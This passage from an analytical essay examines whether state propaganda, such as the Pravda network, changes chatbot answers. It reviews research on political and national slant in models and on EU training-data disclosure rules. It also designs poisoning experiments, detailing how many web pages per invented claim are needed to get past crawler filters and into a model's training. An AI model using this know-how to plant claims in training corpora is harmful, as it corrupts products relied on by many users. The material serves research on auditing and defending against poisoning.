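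NIST, the US government's standards agency, reached a similar overall result to the academic work. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for one DeepSeek model, V3.1, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. NIST was not a disinterested judge, since its announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

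NIST later found a wider gap between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot. The model's answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's line on about 26% of the tested narratives in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. Training on Chinese web text would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would tuning the model mainly to satisfy a Chinese regulator.

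### Left of centre, according to the questionnaire

Researchers usually measure political slant by giving a model a questionnaire written for people. Two common ones are the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which compares a voter's views with the parties' positions. *Large Means Left* (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat on open models such as Llama and Mistral. All of them leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further left.

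*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) criticises the Political Compass Test as scientifically invalid and introduces a measure based on political science that varies the wording of the prompts. The paper classified 88,110 responses from 11 models and concluded that the test exaggerates the slant of some models, including GPT-3.5, and that measurements of slant are often unstable. It still found that models tuned to follow instructions were generally further left than models without that tuning.

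A second problem with forced answers is that some models don't give them. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that some models didn't answer direct questions with yes or no, which made it impossible to calculate their slant. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt can help, but the examples also influence the result.

Even a model that always answers can look more neutral than it is. Suppose a model gives an answer that reflects its real lean *b* on a share *s* of questions, and answers the rest at random. Then

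measured slant = *s* × *b*

A model with *s* = 0.9 would look three times as slanted as one with *s* = 0.3, even if both had the same lean. Larger models tend to follow a questionnaire more reliably, so differences in *s* may explain part of the result in *Large Means Left*. The same problem affects any comparison between a base model, which often ignores the question, and a chat model, which rarely does.

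Small changes in context can also reverse a model's judgement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements. With no author named, average agreement between models was above 90% for every pair, including DeepSeek's model and each of the American ones. But DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model explained that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. A test that used only one of these versions would have made the model look either sympathetic to Taiwan or aligned with Beijing.

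### Following a slant through training

In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues traced models' political leanings to the political content of their pretraining text. Germani and Spitale summarise 2024 research on reward models, which score possible answers during post-training so that the chatbot learns to produce those that people prefer. The research found that some reward models favoured left-leaning statements. The slant persisted even when the researchers trained the reward models on verified facts instead of people's preferences, so the raters' opinions can't be the only cause.

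Models with public training data and saved copies from each training stage now allow more direct comparisons. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. In a validation test, the classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning news articles, so the true imbalance may be larger. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also found more left-leaning than right-leaning material.

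They then measured positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting advice tools, each in 72 versions, with 30 answers per version. For the documents, they calculated

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The models' positions correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. For Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.91–0.92 for the base model and 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. Ceron and colleagues infer that the link between data and answers forms mostly in pretraining, but stress that a correlation doesn't prove the data caused the answers.

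The pretraining corpora correlated even more closely with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would probably correlate almost as well with a corpus it had not been trained on. The result is consistent with the corpus as the source, but it can't show which corpus, or which part of one, a model learned from. Each correlation is also based on only eight points.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed Olmo 3 through the same stages in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, but used non-political questions. They asked the model to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and counted a preference when more than 65% of its 30 answers to a question were the same. They then put each question into 30 everyday situations to see whether the preference persisted.

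| Stage of Olmo 3 | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one in that stage's data | Choices with a strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.7–1.8 | 17.8% |
| Tuning on example conversations | 6.3 | 35.8% |
| Tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 4.5 | 46.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly on maths and code | Not counted | 51.5% |

Preferences became much more common during post-training, but almost all the new ones depended on how the question was worded. Those that survived rewording rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% of all choices between the first stage and the last, and they were much more likely than the others to match the base model's favourite answer. Vo and colleagues took their questions from Olmo 3's post-training data, which may make post-training look more influential than it would be on other subjects. If political opinions follow the same pattern, an audit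 with one wording would mostly detect habits from post-training, while rewording the questions would reveal what the model learned earlier.

### The case for post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that post-training, not pretraining, creates national bias. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models from American, French and Chinese companies. Each question described a clash between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably, A or B. They repeated each question with the countries in the opposite order and with "less justifiably", so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for one country.

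The scores are log-odds, ln(*P*(A) / *P*(B)), where zero is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, which is close to neutral, and the chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese-made models towards it.

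| Chinese-made model | Base version | Chat version | Answers siding with China after an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | 52% |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | 44% |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | 48% |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | 49% |

Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. The last column, calculated from Bladon and Bent's averages, comes from a test in which the models explained themselves in a sentence or two before choosing. In that test even Qwen chose China only about half the time, which Bladon and Bent link to the order of the options. They rely instead on the probability the model gave to each letter after its explanation, which favoured China by about 2.3 to 1. That lean is much weaker than 18 to 1, and users see only the choice.

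The neutral base models are the other weak point. Qwen's base version answered in the right format, putting almost all its probability on A or B, but a model can choose a letter while largely ignoring the story, and its lean would then average out to zero. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training may only make an existing preference measurable. They could test this by asking the base models factual questions in the same format, such as which country's aircraft had crossed the border. A base model that answered those correctly and still showed no preference would be much better evidence of neutrality.

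Qwen's slant seems to come from its weights rather than an instruction. When the researchers told the model to answer as neutrally as possible, its score on the first version of the question fell from +3.09 to +1.37. An instruction can therefore weaken a learned slant considerably without removing it.

### Whether the two positions conflict

Researchers who emphasise corpora and those who emphasise post-training are partly measuring different things. Ceron and colleagues asked about domestic policy in English, where many writers take sides and a model can pick up a prevailing view. Bladon and Bent asked about imaginary clashes between countries, on which a model may have no clear view from its corpus until tuning teaches it to take a side. They also deliberately left out Taiwan and Tiananmen, the subjects on which Chinese companies have the strongest reasons to intervene.

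Studies can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by holding one fixed. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share their pretraining, so the difference between them has to come from later training. Waight and colleagues gave Llama different Chinese texts but the same post-training, and its answers still differed. Either cause can therefore produce a slant without a change in the other. In commercial chatbots, the evidence suggests that post-training is the main influence on how strongly a slant shows, while pretraining probably has more influence on its direction for subjects that people write about a lot. Nobody has measured both contributions in the same commercial model.

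### Slant as evidence of manipulation

These cases weaken any claim that a slanted answer shows that someone manipulated the corpus. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all the corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined, which may reflect who writes online and which pages developers keep rather than a campaign. Raters and reward models can add a lean that nobody intended. xAI and DeepSeek changed their own chatbots' political answers without anyone planting web pages.

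An auditor therefore has to measure the ordinary slant before attributing anything to a campaign. In Bladon and Bent's test with invented countries, Qwen favoured Zhaodong, whose name sounds Chinese (+0.88), and disfavoured Bretherland, whose name sounds English (−1.03), although nobody had published propaganda about either. A chatbot with this slant might also be more likely to treat an invented story as true if it flattered China than if it flattered Britain. Control stories for an audit of Chinese propaganda should therefore flatter China as much as the propaganda does.

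The breadth of a slant is some evidence of its source, but it isn't decisive. Qwen's lean was almost the same for politically charged clashes, such as sovereignty disputes (+3.10 on average), as for routine ones, such as airspace incursions (+3.09). A campaign that planted a few stories should mainly affect what a model says about those stories and their details. But a broad lean could come from either large volumes of state media in the training data or a developer's tuning.

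A government can be responsible for a model's slant without having manipulated a corpus. Waight and colleagues distinguish the control that governments and companies have over their own models from the influence of state media on other models. China has both kinds of influence, and they call for different remedies. A developer elsewhere can filter state media out of its pretraining data, but that doesn't help a company that builds a product on DeepSeek's weights, for which further training may work. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a test by the company CTGT in which a model distilled from DeepSeek's, meaning trained on its outputs, said that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The original model's slant did not always pass to the new one, so auditors need to test each derived model separately.

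## What a conclusive test would need and why it has not been run

To find out for certain whether a campaign changed a chatbot, someone would have to rebuild the chatbot without the campaign's text. Only the developer could do that, and no developer appears to have published such a test. Cheaper tests are less conclusive because they use a smaller model in place of the chatbot, use harmless invented claims in place of the campaign, or establish only what the chatbot was trained on.

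### Building the model twice

The developer would delete the suspect text from the corpus, repeat the pretraining and post-training with the same settings, and ask the original and retrained models the same questions with search off. For the Pravda network, the developer would need to retrain two models, one without the network's own pages and one without its stories wherever they appeared.

The developer would also have to repeat the original run, because two models trained on identical text from different random starting points give somewhat different answers. If those two differ by 3 points on false stories, a gap of 4 points between the models with and without the Pravda pages is very weak evidence that the pages had an effect. Training each kind of model twice would take six runs. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's text data at more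 than 10 trillion tokens, and no company is likely to train on that much text six times to answer a question about one propaganda network.

### Smaller models from the same corpus

A developer could more plausibly train small models on a fraction of the corpus, with and without the suspect text, but it is hard to decide which fraction to use. Suppose 2,000 Pravda pages survived filtering and the small model trains on a random hundredth of the corpus. That sample would contain about 20 of those pages. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the corpus, so 20 pages could easily have no effect where 2,000 would.

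Keeping all 2,000 pages and shrinking everything else creates the opposite error. If a story has ten Pravda pages and 40 fact-checks in the full corpus, the small model would be trained on all ten pages and probably none of the fact-checks. The sensible compromise is to keep all text about the tested stories, true or false, and shrink only the unrelated text.

Small models also retain less of their training data, as Lesci and colleagues found, so finding no effect in a small model wouldn't show that the commercial model was unaffected. Training models of several sizes would show whether the effect grows with size. Outsiders can do all this with an open corpus such as Dolma 3, but the results would be direct evidence only about that corpus and its filters, not ChatGPT's.

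### Publishing a random half

Outsiders can run a strong experiment on commercial chatbots without the companies' help. They invent several hundred harmless claims, publish a randomly chosen half and keep the rest offline. Once models with later training cutoffs come out, they ask the models about every claim with search turned off. Because the published claims were chosen at random, the answers about the unpublished claims show what the models would have said about the published ones if nobody had published them. In the notation of the opening section, the rate for unpublished claims estimates *p₀* and the rate for published claims estimates *p₁*.

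The number of claims depends on how small an effect the tester wants to detect. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would find a difference by chance one time in 20 if there were none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five.

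Suppose the model repeats 2% of the held-back claims, through lucky guesses and agreement with the question, and 10% of the published ones. Then p̄ is 0.06 and

n = (0.658 + 0.278)² / 0.08² ≈ 137

With a few spare, the test needs 140 claims in each group, or 280 in total. The tester should expect the model to repeat about 14 of the 140 published claims and about three of the 140 withheld ones. The number of claims needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks.

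| Rate for held-back claims | Rate for published claims | Claims needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 46 |
| 2% | 10% | 137 |
| 2% | 6% | 375 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |

Asking about each claim ten times would make the verdict on it more stable, but the sample would still be 280 claims. The tester therefore needs to decide in advance how to turn ten answers into one verdict, such as by counting a claim as repeated if its planted detail appears in at least five of them.

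A 2% baseline also requires a planted detail that is hard to guess. Guerra and colleagues claimed online that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow were always red, but a model that had never read the claim might well guess that colour. A detail with about 50 equally likely alternatives, such as an invented surname or a year within a fifty-year span, would keep correct guesses near 2%.

The published claims should go online well before the training cutoff of the models under test, which in practice means waiting a year or more. The tester should also put all 280 claims to a model whose cutoff falls before publication. That model should score about the same on the published and unpublished claims. If it scores higher on the published ones, the random draw was uneven or some of those claims were easier to guess.

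### How many pages for each claim

The calculation assumes that publishing a claim gets it into the corpus, but often it doesn't. If only half the published claims reached the corpus, and the model repeated 10% of those and 2% of the others, the rate for the whole published group would be 6%. The tester would then need 375 claims in each group. Dropping the claims that the crawlers missed would be a mistake, because crawlers cover some sites and subjects more than others, so the remaining claims would no longer be a random half.

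Publishing each claim on many pages makes it more likely that at least one page survives filtering. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of documents survived the filters. If pages passed independently at that rate, a claim published on 40 pages would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Real pages don't pass independently, because a filter that rejects one page from a site will tend to reject others from the same site, so the tester would need many unrelated sites. One surviving page may also well be too few for a model to learn the claim, given that 100 documents were not enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment. A tester who planted 250 pages for each of 140 claims would be putting 35,000 pages of invented material online, which begins to resemble the campaigns under investigation.

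A positive result would still be the best evidence outsiders could produce, since it would cover the whole chain from web page to finished chatbot, including the developer's actual filters and post-training. The result would come from invented claims that nobody contradicts, so it would probably overstate what a campaign can do on a well-covered topic. It also wouldn't show that the Pravda network had succeeded, because nobody can go back and randomise which stories the network published.

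### Spill-over

The comparison fails if publishing some claims changes the answers about the others. A model trained on claims about 140 invented village festivals may become more likely to affirm claims about any village festival, including the held-back ones. That would raise *p₀* and hide part of the effect. Spreading the claims across unrelated subjects reduces the problem.

The held-back claims can also leak. According to OpenAI's summary for Astra, the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. If a tester types the held-back claims into ChatGPT, they could end up in the next model's training data. Opting out of data sharing should prevent this, as should asking questions that omit the planted detail.

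Publicity would do more damage than either. News coverage has already made bixonimania hard to test, so the team would have to keep quiet until it had finished, perhaps for two years. During that time other sites may copy the published pages, and the team would no longer control the number of copies. This doesn't spoil the comparison, since real campaigns get copied too.

### Whether anyone should publish the claims

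A successful experiment would put a falsehood into a product that millions of people use, and the experimenter couldn't take it out. Neither the developer nor the people who read the planted pages would have consented. Even bixonimania, which was meant to be easy to reject, ended up in a medical journal.

Choosing trivial claims about invented places limits the harm. A visible label marking the page as fiction would protect human readers, but it could change the result. The model might learn the claim as fiction, or text-extraction software might drop the label and keep the claim. Taking the pages down early also limits the harm, but it may end the experiment before a crawler visits them.

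A better answer may be to use true statements. A museum or county archive with several hundred catalogue entries that have never been online could publish a random half of them now and the rest two years later. The entries would be accurate, the delay would do the public little harm, and the unpublished half would serve as the control. Training adjusts a model towards the text it is trained on, true or false, so the experiment would measure nearly the same thing as one with invented claims. The main difference is that a developer's filters might be less likely to remove text from an archive than from a propaganda site.

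### Searching the developer's own corpus

A corpus search is the weakest design, because it measures exposure, not change in behaviour, but a developer could probably do it in days. The developer would count documents from the suspect sites before and after each filter, search for copies of the stories elsewhere, and report how many documents on the same subjects contradict them. The search would have to cover model-generated text as well as web pages. OpenAI reports that it trained Astra partly on text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so a claim one of those models had learned could reach Astra through that model's output.

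If the search found no trace of a story in any wording, that would nearly rule out a training-time effect, and investigators could turn to retrieval. If it found 2,000 surviving pages, the dispute would continue, though a developer could then use training-data attribution to estimate the pages' contribution to the model's behaviour. No other test would resolve as many cases for the same effort.

### What keeps outsiders from testing

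Most of the obstacles exist because the companies that could answer the question don't let outsiders examine their training data or post-training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, finds that training data is among the subjects they disclose least about. Outsiders therefore can't choose which text to remove from the corpus, and they can't repeat the post-training.

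Outsiders may also be unable to compare an older model with a newer one, because a company may withdraw the older model before the newer one appears. Undisclosed search can cast doubt on any closed-book result.

Terms of service add a legal risk. Companies commonly forbid collecting answers automatically, trying to extract training data, and bypassing safeguards. A recitation test on thousands of passages involves the first two, and an audit with hostile prompts may involve the third. A researcher could lose their account halfway through a two-year study.

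### The European disclosure rule

The strongest disclosure rule now in force is Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form. The form covers pretraining and post-training but not pages that a chatbot fetches while answering, so the summaries can't help test for retrieval-time effects. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

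Two fields matter for a propaganda network. In one, companies must name the large public datasets they used. In the other, they must list the most relevant domains their own crawlers collected. OpenAI filled in both for Astra on 2 September 2026.

| What the template asks for | What OpenAI wrote for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Name of each large public dataset, with a link | "text from Common Crawl" |
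| How the company chose the parts it used, if it used only part | General mention of filtering and deduplication; no version of Common Crawl |
| Period of the company's own crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| List of the top 10% of crawled domains, by size of content | Categories such as legal and government resources and "region-specific portals"; no domain |

The missing Common Crawl version matters because the archive is public, and anyone who knew which releases OpenAI had used could search them for Pravda pages. The release dates matter too, because DFRLab found about a thousand times as many English Pravda pages in November 2025 as a year earlier. The crawl period runs well past November 2025, so it is possible that Astra was trained on some of the larger batch.

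OpenAI's answers are typical. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reports that no company had named the websites it crawls and that most named Common Crawl without giving a version. It appeared five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The group's later tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one. It grades Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, using the method in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's peer-reviewed *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The best grades went mostly to small developers that favour openness, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The group's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic's summary for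 that model describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl.

Enforcement has at least made companies publish some training-data summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not produced a summary on the template. OpenAI and Google now have several. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary. The number may be smaller, because Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total for safety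 and copyright requests together. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Whether the Pravda network would show up

Even a company that filled in the template perfectly might not reveal that its training data included the Pravda network, because the list of domains covers only what the company crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf. If the Pravda pages came through Common Crawl, the company has to name only Common Crawl.

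If the company's own crawler collected the network's pages, whether its sites appear on the list of the top 10% of domains depends on how the network arranges them. Most domains contribute very little text, so the top 10% is easier to reach than it sounds. At most one domain in ten can have ten or more times the average amount of text, so any domain that large belongs on the list. If a crawl of 2 billion pages covers 40 million domains, the average is 50 pages per domain. A domain with 40,000 pages would be far above ten times the average, even if its pages were short.

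The template also asks for domains in the form "example.com", without any prefix, so the network's national editions would count as a single large entry now that they have moved to news-pravda.com. Before the move, many of its separate domains might have fallen below the cutoff. The sites in an operation built from hundreds of small fake news sites could still fall below it.

This reading of "top 10%" follows the template's wording, but MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the requirement's scope. If a company listed only the largest sites that together supplied 10% of the text, no propaganda network would come close to making the list. Small companies may stop at 1,000 domains, which would probably also leave the network out.

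Nobody would catch an omission, because the Commission says the AI Office will not check whether a company used specific content, and Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that no outside party audits the answers. The Commission recommends that companies tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used material from a particular domain. That is almost the right question, but disclosure is voluntary and intended for owners of protected works. A news agency whose reports the network copies would have a better claim to an answer than a disinformation researcher, although the Commission lists scientific research among the interests the summary should serve.

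The template is mainly meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights, not to expose propaganda, and the Act asks for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". California has a similar law with similar results. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings, from OpenAI and Anthropic, as broad descriptions that stop well short of details about datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that such policies often miss their aims because their designers pay too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

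### Who gains from an open question

The people who run influence operations have little incentive to test their effects carefully. Dougan argues that models need a Russian perspective, and a funder who believes he can supply one has a reason to keep paying. A well-run experiment that found no effect would remove that reason.

Monitoring groups depend on people taking the threat seriously, and some, like NewsGuard, sell services related to it. Their stated case is reasonable on its own terms. NewsGuard calls the problem systemic, and DFRLab argues that small page counts matter now because they will shape later models. But publishing a high rate gets a group headlines, while a two-year randomised experiment might find no effect. Alyukov and colleagues also had an incentive, since a finding that contradicts a famous audit attracts attention too.

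Developers say that the details of their data are trade secrets, and the Commission largely accepted this when it wrote the template. Developers could also argue that publishing exact filtering rules would help propagandists evade the filters. Copyright is probably a bigger concern for developers than either of these. AI Accountability Lab noticed that the summaries mentioned none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training, and a list of crawled domains would help anyone preparing another lawsuit.

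None of these reasons is a strong objection to reporting how many documents from, say, 200 known propaganda domains survived filtering. That count would tell competitors and copyright lawyers almost nothing. Figures for each site could show the operators which domains a developer had blocked, and they could then open new ones, so a developer might give those figures to an independent researcher and publish only the total. A total of zero would look good, but the developer would have to defend it if an outsider's recitation test turned up an RT article. Any other total would probably produce a headline about Russian propaganda in the model, whatever the model's output. As long as no rule requires the number, the company risks less by not publishing it.
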